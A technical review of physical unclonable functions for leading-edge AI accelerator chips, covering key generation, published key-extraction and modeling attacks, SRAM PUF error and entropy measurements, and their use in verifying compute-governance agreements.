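# Physical unclonable functions in leading-edge AI accelerator chips

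## What a PUF is and what it would do in an AI accelerator

A physical unclonable function (PUF) is a circuit or structure whose output depends on random manufacturing variation, so each copy produces a different but repeatable output. Even in chips made from the same design, no two transistors are quite alike. One starts to conduct at a slightly lower voltage than its neighbor, and one wire carries a signal a little faster than another. A PUF amplifies these differences, which most circuits have to tolerate, into ones and zeros that can serve as a fingerprint of the chip or as raw material for a secret key. The silicon version dates from 2002, when Gassend, Clarke and colleagues, in *Silicon Physical Random Functions*, used such differences to tell individual FPGAs (chips whose logic the customer configures) apart. PUFs based on SRAM, a common kind of memory, are now in hundreds of millions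 of devices, according to *SRAM PUF* (Bijnens and van der Leest, 2024), an article from Synopsys, which licenses PUF designs to chip makers.

Interest in PUFs for AI accelerators, the large processors that train and run AI models, comes from the narrower need for an accelerator to prove which chip it is. To do this it needs a secret key, and either somebody has to put the key into the chip or the chip has to make it.

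### Why a serial number will not do

An accelerator can prove its identity much as a website does. It holds a private key, a long random number, and signs messages with it. Anyone with the matching public key can check a signature, but only the holder of the private key can produce one. The verifier sends a new random number each time for the chip to sign, so an attacker can't reuse an old answer. The same key can sign a statement about the software the chip runs. Engineers call both kinds of signed statement attestation.

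NVIDIA's GPUs do this today. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of these chips, describes how each one has an identity key in hardware fuses and a chain of certificates to authenticate it. The attestation report contains 64 records, each with a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of a component such as the firmware, and the verifier compares the hashes with a list of approved values. Anyone who copied the key could sign a report containing the approved values, whatever the chip was really running.

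Proposals for verifying international agreements on AI rely on the same mechanism. Inspectors would want to know which accelerators exist and where they are. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares a registry that follows each chip from fabrication to destruction with the accounting that inspectors do for nuclear material. Such a registry needs identifiers that a chip's owner cannot forge. A smuggler can print a serial number on another package, and any computer can send it. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call basic serial numbers "not adversarially robust" and suggest an identifier based on a private key or a PUF. Remote location checks also need the key. Servers at known places time the chip's signed reply, and because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within one millisecond means the signer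 is within 150 kilometers. If someone extracts the key, a machine near the server can answer for a chip on another continent.

### A stored key and a regenerated key

Chips conventionally store the key in one-time-programmable (OTP) memory, on-chip fuses or antifuses that can be written only once and keep their value without power. A machine on the factory floor may inject the key, and secrets can leak at this step. Moyer's *PUFs Generate Native Keys to Secure SoCs* describes a company that loads identifiers outside a secure facility to save money and later finds several chips using the same one. But a chip can also generate the key with its own random number generator and burn it into its own fuses. ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2020), the international standard on PUFs, describes this as an existing practice in cryptographic hardware. The common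 argument for PUFs is that nobody has to inject a secret, but OTP memory has the same advantage when the chip generates its own key.

The better argument for a PUF is that nonvolatile memory keeps its stored bits when the chip is switched off. *Defense-in-Depth* (2019), a paper on protecting chip designs from theft, identifies this as the main vulnerability of such memory, because an attacker can work on the unpowered chip while none of its defenses are running.

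For a long time the industry treated antifuses as an exception. An antifuse starts as an open circuit, and programming it with a high voltage creates a conducting path through an insulating layer about a nanometer thick. The path is too small for an ordinary electron microscope to show. In *Extraction of Secrets from 40nm CMOS Gate Dielectric Breakdown Antifuses*, Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues (2025) estimate that imaging a 256-bit key bit by bit with a more powerful instrument would cost over half a million dollars, and they describe a much cheaper method. They polished a commercial microcontroller down to its lowest wiring and scanned it with a focused ion beam. Charge drained away through the programmed cells and built up on the others, so the two differed clearly in brightness. The work took a day of preparation and a few hours on an instrument that a university laboratory will rent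 out for around $200 an hour.

It is less clear how much this should worry an accelerator designer. The attack reads two adjacent cells together without revealing which of them holds the one, so a designer can write the opposite value into the neighboring cell and the basic version of the attack will return only ones. Zonenberg and colleagues expect to get around this defense. They worked on a 40-nanometer chip, several generations behind any current accelerator, though they argue that the physics carries over to other factories and processes. The polishing also destroys the chip. Destroying one microcontroller is worthwhile for a firmware key that a million others share, but an accelerator's identity key is unique, so an attacker who destroys a working accelerator can sign only as that chip. That could still be worthwhile, for instance if ordinary software then used the key to report that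 the chip was sitting idle in its declared rack.

A chip with a PUF regenerates its key when needed and then discards it, so an unpowered chip has no key present, according to Bijnens and van der Leest. This vendor description is correct but incomplete, because the variation that produces the key remains in the silicon. An attacker with an unpowered chip would have to work out from that variation how each cell would behave under power, which is much harder than telling a blown antifuse from an intact one.

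The protection weakens once the chip is powered on. According to Petrie and Aarne (2025) in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, the PUF's output then travels over data buses and sits in registers, where an attacker might read it with microscopic probes or with a laser that senses voltages through the silicon. Synopsys reports that laboratories have tried lasers, ion beams and probes on its PUFs without success, but it doesn't give enough detail for an outsider to judge the attempts. "Unclonable" also describes only the circuit, so anyone can copy the key once it leaks.

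### Enrollment and reconstruction

A PUF's readings vary slightly from one to the next. Some cells are so close to balance that heat or electrical noise can change their values between readings. A key with even one wrong bit is useless, so the chip needs a way to recover the original key from a noisy reading.

The process starts with enrollment, the first reading of the PUF, usually at the factory. The chip takes the reading, sets a key, and computes helper data, which relates the reading to a codeword of an error-correcting code without revealing the key. It stores the helper data and discards the reading and the key. Reconstruction happens at a later power-up. The chip takes a new reading, which differs from the first in some bits, combines it with the helper data, and corrects the errors to recover the same key. A final hashing step smooths out any patterns in the raw bits so that the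 key looks uniformly random. Synopsys gets a 256-bit key from about a kilobyte of memory, or roughly 32 cells per key bit. The extra cells are needed for error correction and to compensate for the cells' imperfect randomness.

Helper data do not have to be secret, so they can be stored in a separate flash chip on the circuit board. They work only with the chip that produced them. They must stay intact, because any change, malicious or accidental, prevents the key from being reconstructed. A PUF therefore still depends on nonvolatile memory.

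An accelerator must also derive a private and a public key from the PUF key and export the public key for the manufacturer to certify. The secret no longer needs protection on the factory floor, but someone the verifier trusts still has to make sure that the public key came from a real accelerator and not from a laptop. Moyer's claim that a PUF makes secure manufacturing unnecessary therefore seems too strong for this use.

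### Weak and strong PUFs

*Physical Unclonable Functions and Applications*, by Herder, Yu and colleagues, divides PUFs into two primary types, weak and strong. An input to a PUF is called a challenge and the output a response. The terms "weak" and "strong" refer to how many challenges a PUF accepts, not how secure it is. A weak PUF accepts few challenges, perhaps only one, and its main use is to supply a key. A strong PUF accepts so many that nobody could record all the responses. ISO/IEC has tried to replace the terms with "confined" and "extensive", arguing that "weak" is an inaccurate description, but papers from 2026 still use the old terms.

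The standard example of a strong PUF is the arbiter PUF. Two copies of a signal race along parallel paths through a row of stages. Each bit of the challenge determines whether the paths cross at one stage, and the response depends on which copy arrives first. A row of 64 stages accepts 2^64 different challenges, about 18 billion billion. This allows authentication without any key. *DUFT* (2026), a paper on authentication with memory-based PUFs, describes how a server collects challenge-response pairs from the device in a secure environment, stores them, and later sends one of the challenges to check whether the device returns the right response. The response can contain a few wrong bits, because the server only checks whether it is close enough to the stored one.

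This scheme is the wrong one for accelerators. All 2^64 responses depend on the delays of the same 64 stages, so given enough challenge-response pairs, a program can estimate the delays and predict the rest. *Cross-Layer Roots of Trust* (2026) describes how Rührmair and colleagues used machine learning to model several strong PUFs this way, and how neural networks were later used to model more complex arbiter designs that combine several races or feed one result into another. It concludes that designers cannot infer resistance to modeling from the number of challenges and have to test it separately.

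Another problem, which no improvement in the circuit would remove, is that whoever holds the list of responses can impersonate the chip. Under an agreement between rival governments, each government would need its own secret list for every accelerator, and would use it up one challenge-response pair at a time. With a public key, every party can hold the same key and use it forever. The literature has moved toward using keys even outside treaties. *Building Secure SRAM PUF Key Generators on Resource Constrained Devices* (2019) cites a review of strong-PUF protocols which concluded that secure authentication is better built on a key derived from a PUF.

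Petrie and Aarne also consider strong PUFs because a chip that can make many keys would not have to expose the same secret bits to a probe repeatedly. But they note that the chip needs the original key to decrypt data it encrypted earlier, so it must read the same bits again anyway. Accelerators therefore need weak PUFs, and these must meet the requirement that *Synthesis of a Semiconducting 2D Material for Novel Strong PUFs* (2023) states for all key generation, that every error be corrected.

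### What a PUF leaves to other parts of the chip

A PUF is supposed to produce the same output today as it did a year ago, so it cannot record anything that happened in between. Several functions that an AI agreement might require of an accelerator depend on such a record.

A PUF alone cannot provide rollback protection, which stops an owner from reinstalling old firmware with a known security hole. The chip compares the firmware's version number with a value in secure memory that increases over time. Encrypting that value under the PUF key and storing it outside the chip does not prevent rollback, because the owner can save a copy of the encrypted file and restore it after the value advances, and the old copy still decrypts correctly. The chip needs some internal memory whose value can only increase. OTP fuses can provide this, using one fuse per increment, so an accelerator with a PUF would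 probably still keep some fuses.

Scher and Thiergart discuss an operating license for a fixed amount of computation. Such a license needs a counter too, and a license with an expiry date needs a clock. Petrie and Aarne list accurate timekeeping, confidential storage and access to workload data as separate requirements for the hardware they propose. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) considers chips that log traces of their activity for later confidential analysis. A PUF key could sign such a log to show which chip it came from, but other circuits have to observe the activity and other memory has to store the record.

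### Four measures of a PUF

Engineers judge a PUF by a few metrics, most of which can be misleading on their own. For example, a PUF might have 1,000 cells that each produce one bit.

The bit error rate is the fraction of bits that differ from their enrolled values in a later reading. If 60 of the 1,000 bits differ, the rate is 6%. At that rate, a chip that used 256 of these bits directly as a key would get about 15 of them wrong each time. If the errors were independent, it would get the whole key right about once in 7.6 million attempts.

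Uniqueness is the distance between two chips, meaning the fraction of positions where their bits differ. If chip A and chip B differ in 497 of 1,000 positions, the distance is 49.7%. The ideal is 50%, not 100%, because if every bit differed, anyone who knew A's bits could flip them to get B's. With 1,000 fair and independent bits, chance alone moves the distance by a percentage point or two, so 49.7% is unremarkable, while 40% would suggest that the chips share some pattern. A verifier who only wants to recognize a chip can set a threshold between 6% and 50% and accept any reading within that distance.

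Bias is the tendency of the cells to produce one value more often than the other. A PUF with 600 ones among its 1,000 bits has a bias of 60%, where 50% is ideal.

Min-entropy measures how much an attacker does not know, and it is the most important number for a key. If the most likely value of a reading has probability *p*, its min-entropy is −log₂ *p* bits. A fair bit has a min-entropy of 1, while a bit that comes out as one 60% of the time has −log₂ 0.6, or about 0.74. So 256 such cells, if independent, hold about 189 bits of min-entropy. A designer who wants 256 bits needs at least 348 cells, plus more to make up for the entropy lost to error correction. This shortfall is barely visible in uniqueness measurements, since two chips with this bias would still differ in 48% of positions (2 × 0.6 × 0.4).

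Correlation between cells is harder to spot. Suppose that every second cell in a 1,000-cell PUF always copies its neighbor. The bit error rate, the average distance between chips and the bias could all be perfect, yet the cells would hold only 500 bits of min-entropy. Any published min-entropy figure therefore depends on assumptions about how the cells are related, which measurements can refute but not prove. This may be why ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2022), the companion standard on testing, calls for evaluators to inspect the design rationale as well as compare statistics with thresholds.

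### What the foundry must add

Researchers have proposed more than 40 kinds of PUF. For an accelerator, it is most useful to sort them by what the foundry, the company that manufactures the chip, must add to make each one. The accelerators covered here are made on 5-nanometer processes (N5 and N4P at the Taiwanese foundry TSMC) or 3-nanometer ones (N3E and N3P). These numbers are labels for generations of manufacturing process, or nodes, and not measurements of any length on the chip. Designers normally use such a process as the foundry offers it, with the transistors and wiring already available for logic chips and no added masks, materials or steps. "Standard CMOS" here means a process used this way. Moyer observes that the industry has to vet every new PUF approach, which takes time and effort, and that few have reached production.

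| What the foundry must add | Example | Where the randomness comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (standard CMOS) | Ordinary on-chip memory, read at power-up | Small mismatches between transistors |
| A relaxed design rule | Vertical connections drawn smaller than the foundry's rules allow | Whether each connection happens to form |
| A mask or material | Resistive memory, or a two-dimensional semiconductor | How a conducting filament forms, or disorder in the new material |
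| Special packaging | A conductive mesh in the wall of an enclosure | Electrical properties of the mesh |

Adding to standard CMOS can make a PUF sensitive to physical tampering. In the enclosure that Petrie and Aarne describe, cutting through the wall would change the mesh and so destroy the key, whereas a hole in the package would not affect a PUF made of transistors. But a careless or dishonest manufacturer could weaken a separate step that exists only to create randomness, while leaving the rest of the chip alone. Ordinary transistor variation is harder to interfere with, since foundries have strong commercial reasons to eliminate it and have not managed to. This resistance to interference could matter more than the price of a mask to a government that does not trust the other side's chip supplier.

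## How SRAM cells give each chip a repeatable pattern

Static random-access memory (SRAM) makes up a processor's caches and registers, and a large accelerator contains tens of megabytes of it. SRAM loses its contents when the power goes off. Software normally writes to a cell before reading it, so the cell's value at power-up doesn't matter. An SRAM PUF reads the cells before anything has written to them. Most cells power up with the same value nearly every time, and a given cell's usual value varies from chip to chip.

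### One cell at power-up

The standard SRAM cell has six transistors. Four of them form two inverters, circuits whose output is the opposite of their input. In each inverter, a p-type transistor (pFET) pulls the output up to the supply voltage and an n-type transistor (nFET) pulls it down to ground. Each inverter's output drives the other's input, so the cell can settle with the left output high and the right one low, or the reverse. One state represents a one and the other a zero. The last two transistors connect the cell to the wires for reading and writing and stay off at power-up.

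With the power off, both outputs are at zero volts. Suppose the left pFET starts to conduct when the supply reaches 0.30 volts, its threshold voltage, and the right one at 0.32. As the supply rises, the left pFET turns on first and begins to charge the left output, which is also the right inverter's input. The rising input weakens the right pFET and turns on the right nFET, which holds the right output near ground. The low right output keeps the left pFET fully on. The small difference between the outputs therefore grows until the left one reaches the full supply voltage and the right one is at zero.

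Bijnens and van der Leest describe this as a race between the two pFETs, which is a slight simplification. Masoumian, Selimis and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Static Noise Margin for FinFET based SRAM PUFs*, simulated a 16-nanometer cell and found that changing the channel length of an nFET unbalanced the cell more than changing that of a pFET. Either way, the outcome depends on the difference between transistors, not on their absolute thresholds. Heat lowers the thresholds on both sides together, so the difference changes less than the thresholds do, though it still changes somewhat.

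### Why the transistors differ

Pelgrom, Duinmaijer and Welbers published the standard rule for mismatch in 1989. For two neighboring transistors of the same design, the difference in threshold voltage has a spread (standard deviation) of

σ(ΔV) = A / √(W × L)

where W and L are the width and length of the channel and A is a constant of the process. A larger transistor averages over more of the random irregularities in its material. If a designer halves both the width and the length, the area falls to a quarter and the spread doubles. SRAM cells usually have transistors close to the smallest the process allows, so their mismatch is large. Torrens, Alheyasat and colleagues (2022), in *SRAM-Based PUF Reliability Prediction Using Cell-Imbalance Characterization in the State Space Diagram*, point out a conflict here: a memory designer wants balanced cells, which store data more dependably, while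 a PUF designer wants unbalanced ones.

Geert-Jan Schrijen, writing for the PUF vendor Intrinsic ID, uses Pelgrom's rule to argue that SRAM PUFs should not get noisier at newer nodes, and reports that nodes down to 7 nanometers often show fewer bit flips. The rule alone doesn't establish this, because the constant A changes between processes and small cells also have more noise. *Estimation during Design Phases of Suitable SRAM Cells for PUF Applications* (2024) models the thermal noise at each point in the cell as a normal distribution whose spread depends on temperature T and capacitance C. The usual formula for the spread is √(kT/C), where k is Boltzmann's constant. Capacitance falls roughly in proportion to transistor area, so noise could grow about as fast as mismatch when a cell shrinks.

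The source of the mismatch has changed too. In older, flat transistors, much of it came from the random placement of dopants, the impurity atoms that set the threshold. TSMC's 5- and 3-nanometer processes use FinFETs, in which the channel is a thin upright fin with the gate wrapped around three sides. FinFETs need less doping, so the shape of the channel matters more, as Masoumian and colleagues explain. Transistors differ in fin thickness, channel length, insulator thickness and the work function of the gate metal, a property that shifts the threshold. A variation that affects a whole region of the chip equally, such as a change in fin height, is of little use to a PUF because it shifts both inverters together.

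The width of a FinFET also comes in whole fins, so W in Pelgrom's rule can change only in steps, and a designer can't make a PUF cell slightly narrower to increase its mismatch. Nanosheet transistors, which TSMC introduces at 2 nanometers, replace the fin with a stack of horizontal sheets and wrap the gate around each one. The thickness and width of the sheets and the metal between them should then become the main sources of mismatch. The power-up race would be the same, but its error rate would have to be measured again.

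### A model of skew and noise

A simple model explains most of the behavior of SRAM PUFs. Let M be a cell's skew, the amount by which its transistors bias it toward one (if positive) or zero (if negative). Manufacturing fixes M for each cell, and across many cells M is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σM. Each power-up adds new noise, N, which is also normally distributed, with mean zero and standard deviation σN. The cell starts as one if M + N is positive and as zero if it is negative.

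Two readings of a cell share the same M but have different noise. The correlation between the two sums is therefore σM² / (σM² + σN²). Two normal variables with mean zero and correlation ρ have opposite signs with probability arccos(ρ)/π, so

P(two readings disagree) = arccos(σM² / (σM² + σN²)) / π

If mismatch is ten times as large as noise (σM = 10σN), the correlation is 100/101. Its arccosine is 0.141 radians, and dividing by π gives about 4.5%. With no mismatch, the formula gives 50%, as expected for a coin toss.

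*Using Convolutional Codes for Key Extraction in SRAM Physical Unclonable Functions* (2017) expresses the same model as a distribution of each cell's probability of producing a one. It sets noise to 0.51 times mismatch, which corresponds to a 15% error rate. Work on error correction often assumes this rate, but most memories have much lower error rates at room temperature.

Published error rates are not always comparable, because some studies compare a reading with an earlier reading and others compare it with each cell's preferred value, the one it produces most often. In the worked case, two readings disagree in 4.5% of cells, but a single reading differs from the preferred values in only 3.2%. Torrens and colleagues also report an error rate of 4.5%, but they measure it against preferred values. In the model, that would correspond to a difference of about 6.4% between two readings.

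Nearly balanced cells cause most of the disagreements. With σM = 10σN, the 8% of cells with a skew smaller than one σN produce about 73% of the disagreements, and the 16% with a skew below two σN produce 97%. Half of all cells have a skew of more than 6.7σN, and in the model, each of these gives the wrong value less than once in 100 billion readings.

Measurements partly support this picture. *A Proof of Concept SRAM-based Physically Unclonable Function (PUF) Key Generation Mechanism* (2019) reports powering memories up repeatedly and dropping every erratic cell. The error rate of the remaining cells fell from about 3% to 1% after four cycles, 0.05% after about 50 and 0.01% after 1,000. Starting from 3%, the model predicts about 0.75%, 0.05% and 0.002%. These predictions are close for the first 50 cycles but too low by 1,000, which suggests that some cells are erratic for reasons other than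 ordinary thermal noise.

Wang, Selimis and colleagues (2020) provide another check of the model in *Long-term Continuous Assessment of SRAM PUF and Source of Random Numbers*. They read the memory of each of 16 microcontroller boards 1,000 times, and found that 2.49% of bits differed from the first reading and 62.7% of bits were ones. With a bias toward one added, the model reproduces both figures if mismatch is about 17 times noise. It then predicts that about 86% of cells will give the same value in all 1,000 readings, and the measured share was 85.9%.

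The model is less accurate for the chip that Torrens and colleagues measured. They powered up 16,384 cells 1,000 times and found that 8% had no clear preference, meaning they produced a one between roughly 9% and 91% of the time. The model predicts 15% from the chip's error rate. Measuring the number of unstable cells on each design is therefore more reliable than deriving it from an average.

Many error-correction calculations treat every bit as equally likely to flip. *A statistical noise model for a class of Physically Unclonable Functions* (2014) shows that the number of errors no longer follows the usual binomial distribution when the flip probability varies between cells. *DUFT* also drops the assumption that flips are independent, and sets the strength of its code from the measured mean and spread of the error count.

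### What measured chips show

*Comparative analysis of SRAM memories used as PUF primitives* (Schrijen and van der Leest) provides the widest comparison of older memories, with tests of seven types from 180 to 65 nanometers. The main source for FinFETs is *Reliability Analysis of FinFET-Based SRAM PUFs for 16nm, 14nm, and 7nm Technology* (Masoumian, Selimis and colleagues, 2022), which reports measurements on commercial chips from NVIDIA, NXP and Xilinx. *Modeling and Analysis of Aging Impact on SRAM PUFs for Advanced FinFET* (Masoumian, Maes and colleagues, 2025) adds room-temperature figures at 14 nanometers.

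| Node | Memory | Error rate | Share of ones | Distance between chips | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 nm | IDT, 8 chips | 2.8% | 42.1% | 48.6% | Schrijen and van der Leest |
| 150 nm | Cypress, 8 chips | 3.5% | 50.1% | 49.9% | same |
| 130 nm | Faraday, 40 memories | 4.5% | 53.5% | 46.7% | same |
| 130 nm | Virage, 40 memories | 4.8% | 50.1% | 45.1% | same |
| 90 nm | Virage 32-bit, 34 memories | 2.9% | 49.3% | 49.7% | same |
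| 90 nm | Virage 64-bit, 34 memories | 3.5% | 49.2% | 49.6% | same |
| 65 nm | Cypress, 10 chips | 3.8% | 49.7% | 50.0% | same |
| 65 nm | Research chip | 4.5% (against preferred values) | 49.6% | 49.8% | Torrens and colleagues |
| Not named | Microcontroller, 16 boards | 2.5% | 62.7% | 46.8% | Wang and colleagues |
| 16 nm | NVIDIA | up to 14% | not given | not given | Masoumian and colleagues, 2022 |
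| 14 nm | NXP | up to 10% | not given | not given | same |
| 14 nm | NXP, 2 boards | 4–6% | not given | not given | Masoumian and colleagues, 2025 |
| 7 nm | Xilinx | up to 11% | not given | not given | Masoumian and colleagues, 2022 |

The error rates marked "up to" are the worst across a range of temperatures, so they don't show that FinFETs are noisier than older transistors. The others are averages or ranges at room temperature, and they show no clear trend from 180 to 14 nanometers. The lack of a trend is what one would expect if mismatch and noise grow together.

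Three of the memories have a distance between chips below 47%, but not all for the same reason. In the microcontrollers of Wang and colleagues, 62.7% of the bits are ones, and that bias alone would reduce the distance to the measured 46.8%. The 130-nanometer Virage memory has an almost perfect balance of ones and zeros, yet its distance is only 45.1%. Some positions must tend toward one across chips, while others tend toward zero and balance the total. The distance is about what it would be if half the positions came up as one 66% of the time and the other half 34%. An attacker who had studied other chips of the same type could exploit these tendencies. The 130-nanometer Faraday memory seems to have a milder form of the same problem, since its 53.5% share of ones would alone reduce the distance only to 49.8%, not to the measured 46.7%.

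The 7-nanometer result is the most relevant to accelerators. It comes from a Xilinx Versal AI Core chip, which TSMC made, and the paper describes its 14- and 7-nanometer silicon results as the first in the literature. But the evidence is limited. The paper doesn't give the number of chips or the distance between them, and it reports a maximum of 14% in one place and "less than 13%" in another. Several of its researchers worked for Intrinsic ID, which sold SRAM PUFs.

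There appear to be no published silicon measurements of SRAM PUFs below 7 nanometers, including on nanosheets. Bijnens and van der Leest write that the technology has scaled to the smallest nodes available in extensive testing, but they give no figures by node. A sharp jump in the error rate at 5 or 3 nanometers would be surprising, because those chips still use FinFETs and SRAM cells are shrinking more slowly, but this is an extrapolation. Simulations can't fully replace the missing measurements. Even at 65 nanometers, Torrens and colleagues could not reproduce their measured distribution of power-up values by electrical simulation.

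Simulations suggest that the choice of memory cell affects the error rate. In the 2022 paper, simulated 16- and 14-nanometer high-performance cells had error rates of 1% to 3%, compared with 6% to 12% for low-power cells, because the same manufacturing variation unbalanced the high-performance cells more. The simulations used public transistor models, not a foundry's own, so the ordering is more believable than the percentages.

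### Layout and orientation

A cell's preference is not always independent of its neighbors and its location on the chip, although Bijnens and van der Leest write that it is. *Modeling and Analysis of SRAM PUF Bias Patterns in 14nm and 7nm* (Masoumian, Maes and colleagues, 2023) reports stripes in the power-up pattern. On the 7-nanometer Xilinx chip, groups of 32 bits alternately favored one and zero. On the 14-nanometer NXP chip, the groups were 64 bits wide. The bias grew with temperature, and at its strongest around 58% of the bits in a stripe on the 7-nanometer chip had the favored value.

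Such stripes cancel out in the overall share of ones and hardly show up in the distance between chips. But anyone who knows the layout can tell whether each bit is more likely to be a one or a zero. A bit with a 58% chance of being one has a min-entropy of only 0.79 bits.

Masoumian and colleagues trace the stripes to the power lines inside the memory. The two inverters of a cell can draw from different supply lines, and slightly higher resistance on one side slows that inverter during power-up. Memory layouts also mirror some of the cells, so the same imbalance favors 1 in some columns and 0 in others. Their simulation reproduced the trends, but they had chosen its resistance and capacitance to match the measurements, so the agreement is weaker evidence for their explanation. Some of their other designs showed no such pattern. They propose connecting both inverters of a cell to the same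 supply line, but a customer who uses the foundry's cell unmodified can't make that change.

To study the effect of layout, Abideen, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Orientation on the Bias of SRAM-Based PUFs*, built a 65-nanometer chip with 11 memories in different sizes and orientations. They measured 50 copies and found error rates between 5.0% and 9.1%. The width of the stripes depended on the number of bits in a word and on how many columns shared a read circuit. Moving a memory elsewhere on the chip had no effect, but two of the orientations, a 270-degree rotation and a mirrored 90-degree rotation, reversed the bias, so groups that had favored 1 favored 0 instead.

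Abideen and colleagues suggest that the direction of the cells or of the doping step might explain the reversal, and they rule out the chip's power planning. The supply-line explanation could still hold, because the lines inside a memory turn with it, while the chip's main power grid does not. All 50 chips came from one wafer, so the experiment can't show whether the pattern is the same across production lots.

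A designer can use a memory with stripes if the entropy estimate accounts for them. Abideen and colleagues flipped the bits at every position where the bias pattern has a one, so that the stripes would not cancel out in the count, and then counted the ones. In the worst case, 62.2% were ones, which leaves 0.685 bits of min-entropy per cell. This calculation requires measurements of the exact memory the product will use, in the same orientation.

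### Using a memory block on a large chip

A 256-bit key needs roughly one kilobyte of SRAM, which takes up a trivial area on an accelerator. It is harder to read that SRAM before something else writes to it. Van Aubel, Bernstein and Niederhagen (2015), in *Investigating SRAM PUFs in large CPUs and GPUs*, searched for usable power-up values in ordinary PC hardware. They modified the Linux kernel to save a set of processor registers as early as it could. On two AMD machines, the second core's registers contained only zeros, while the first core's contained fragments of text, such as "GNU core", apparently left by the program that starts the operating system. They then tested earlier stages of startup on one of the machines and found neither registers nor caches usable. An older NVIDIA graphics card exposed enough untouched SRAM for a PUF, but a newer one did not.

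Memory that any program can read is a poor place for a secret, even if it is left untouched. An accelerator's designers would want a small dedicated memory that only the PUF logic can reach. Bijnens and van der Leest also allow a PUF to use part of a larger memory. Reserving a few rows would save some area, but every other circuit with access to that memory would have to be reliably locked out of those rows. *Physical and Mechatronic Security, Technologies and Future Trends for Vehicular Environment* (2018) makes the same case for dedicated memory in FPGAs. Their general-purpose memory resets to zero after power-up, so a PUF needs its own protected SRAM and a way to control when that SRAM powers up.

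The startup sequence of a large chip can interfere in several ways:

- Memory self-test writes known patterns into every cell. The PUF logic must read its block first, or the self-test must skip it.
- Memory repair replaces faulty rows or columns with spares, using a list in the chip's fuses. If the list changes after enrollment, or takes effect only after the PUF reading, some bits will come from different cells. The simplest solution is to leave the PUF block out of repair, since a few faulty cells matter less to a PUF than to a memory.
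- Error-correcting circuits on ordinary memories would treat the random power-up values as corrupted data and might alter them, so the PUF needs the raw bits.
- Test and debug ports can often read memory directly. The chip has to block this path to the PUF block once it leaves the factory.

Power gating, which switches off idle parts of the chip to save energy, can also interfere with PUF readings, because a cell that loses power only briefly may keep its old value through charge left on its wires. The 2019 experiment on erratic cells needed a complete power-off before every reading, and Wang and colleagues left their boards off for 1.6 seconds in each cycle. A warm reset, which restarts the chip without removing power, produces no new PUF reading. Giving the PUF block its own power switch solves both problems if the block stays off long enough. It also lets the chip retry a failed reconstruction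 without restarting everything else.

The switch also determines how fast the supply voltage rises. Schrijen and van der Leest note that cells settle during the first half of the rise, which fits their finding that the final voltage hardly affected the errors. The speed of the rise might matter more. In the 2025 simulations at 14 nanometers, rise times from 1 to 50 microseconds changed the error rate only marginally, with slower rises doing slightly better. In the 2023 simulations, a 50-microsecond rise removed the stripes and faster ones strengthened them. Neither team could vary the speed on real chips. A slow rise therefore seems the safer design, and it has little downside on a block this small. The values the block stores after the reading also affect how its cells age.

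### Moving to a new node

The SRAM PUF is the easiest type to move from one process to the next because its source of randomness, the SRAM cell, is already available in every logic process. Foundries develop a dense SRAM cell for each node, and chip designers generate memories from it with a program called a memory compiler. Abideen and colleagues note that these standard memories can serve as PUFs without modification. The remaining circuits, which read the cells, correct errors and derive the key, are ordinary digital logic that design software can translate to any process.

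An SRAM PUF can take less layout work than other PUF types. In *PUFs*, Katzenbeisser, Kocabaş and colleagues compared five types built together on each of 96 chips from TSMC's 65-nanometer process. For the arbiter PUF, the designers drew custom layouts to make the two signal paths symmetric and balanced the electrical load of the wires. The ring oscillator PUF, which compares the speeds of small oscillating circuits, needed identical layout blocks for its oscillators. For the SRAM PUF, TSMC's memory compiler generated the layout. The SRAM PUF was also robust and had high entropy, while the arbiter PUF had very low entropy despite its custom layout.

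A new node still requires new measurements. The foundry can change the cell, its power lines or the way the compiler arranges the columns, and each change can alter the error rate or the stripes. Bijnens and van der Leest write that the customer has "no need for time-consuming qualification and chip testing". The 2023 paper on stripes, several of whose authors worked for the same business, calls it critical to analyze temperature, noise and supply rise time on advanced SRAM PUFs before deploying them. No public measurements can replace the designer's own for an accelerator at 5 or 3 nanometers, so the 2023 paper's position is more convincing.

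## Purpose-built transistor circuits tested at 5 and 3 nanometers

An SRAM PUF uses the foundry's standard memory cell, so a customer can do little if that cell proves noisy or striped. A designer can instead draw a new cell that serves only as a PUF. This is still standard CMOS, made of ordinary transistors and wiring, but the designer can choose a circuit that amplifies mismatch more strongly and add switches to test how firmly each cell holds its value. A more stable cell also needs less error correction. However, an engineer has to lay out the cell for each process and show that it works there. Teams from NVIDIA, from Samsung, and from the University of Vermont with the chip company Marvell have done this at 5 or 3 nanometers, where there are no public measurements of SRAM PUFs.

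### From races to amplifiers

Some of the earliest silicon PUFs compare the speeds of ring oscillators. A ring oscillator is a loop with an odd number of inverters, so a signal in it never settles and keeps circulating. The PUF counts the cycles of two identically designed rings over a fixed time and outputs a one if the first ring is faster. *Weak Physycally Unclonable Functions in CMOS Technology* (Vatalaro, De Rose and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons why the results are unstable. Most rings run close to the average speed, so many pairs are nearly equal and noise determines which ring measures faster. The rings in a pair can also respond differently to heat, so the one that is slightly faster at 25°C may be slower at 90°C.

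The arbiter PUF also depends on a race, and near ties make its responses unreliable too. *An Eye-Opening Arbiter PUF for Fingerprint Generation* (Driemeyer, Mandry and colleagues, 2025) reports a 28-nanometer version that detects and masks unreliable responses, with an error rate of 2 × 10⁻⁸.

Amplifier cells avoid the race. Every inverter has a switching voltage, the input voltage at which its output equals its input. If a wire connects the output back to the input, the inverter settles at this voltage, for example 400 millivolts. The cell feeds that voltage into a second inverter of identical design. Without mismatch, the second inverter's output would also be 400 millivolts. But if its switching voltage is 405 millivolts, its input is 5 millivolts too low, and with a gain of 40, its output rises by 200 millivolts. Further stages amplify the signal until it reaches the supply voltage or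 ground, which the chip can read as a bit. A mismatch in the other direction produces the opposite bit.

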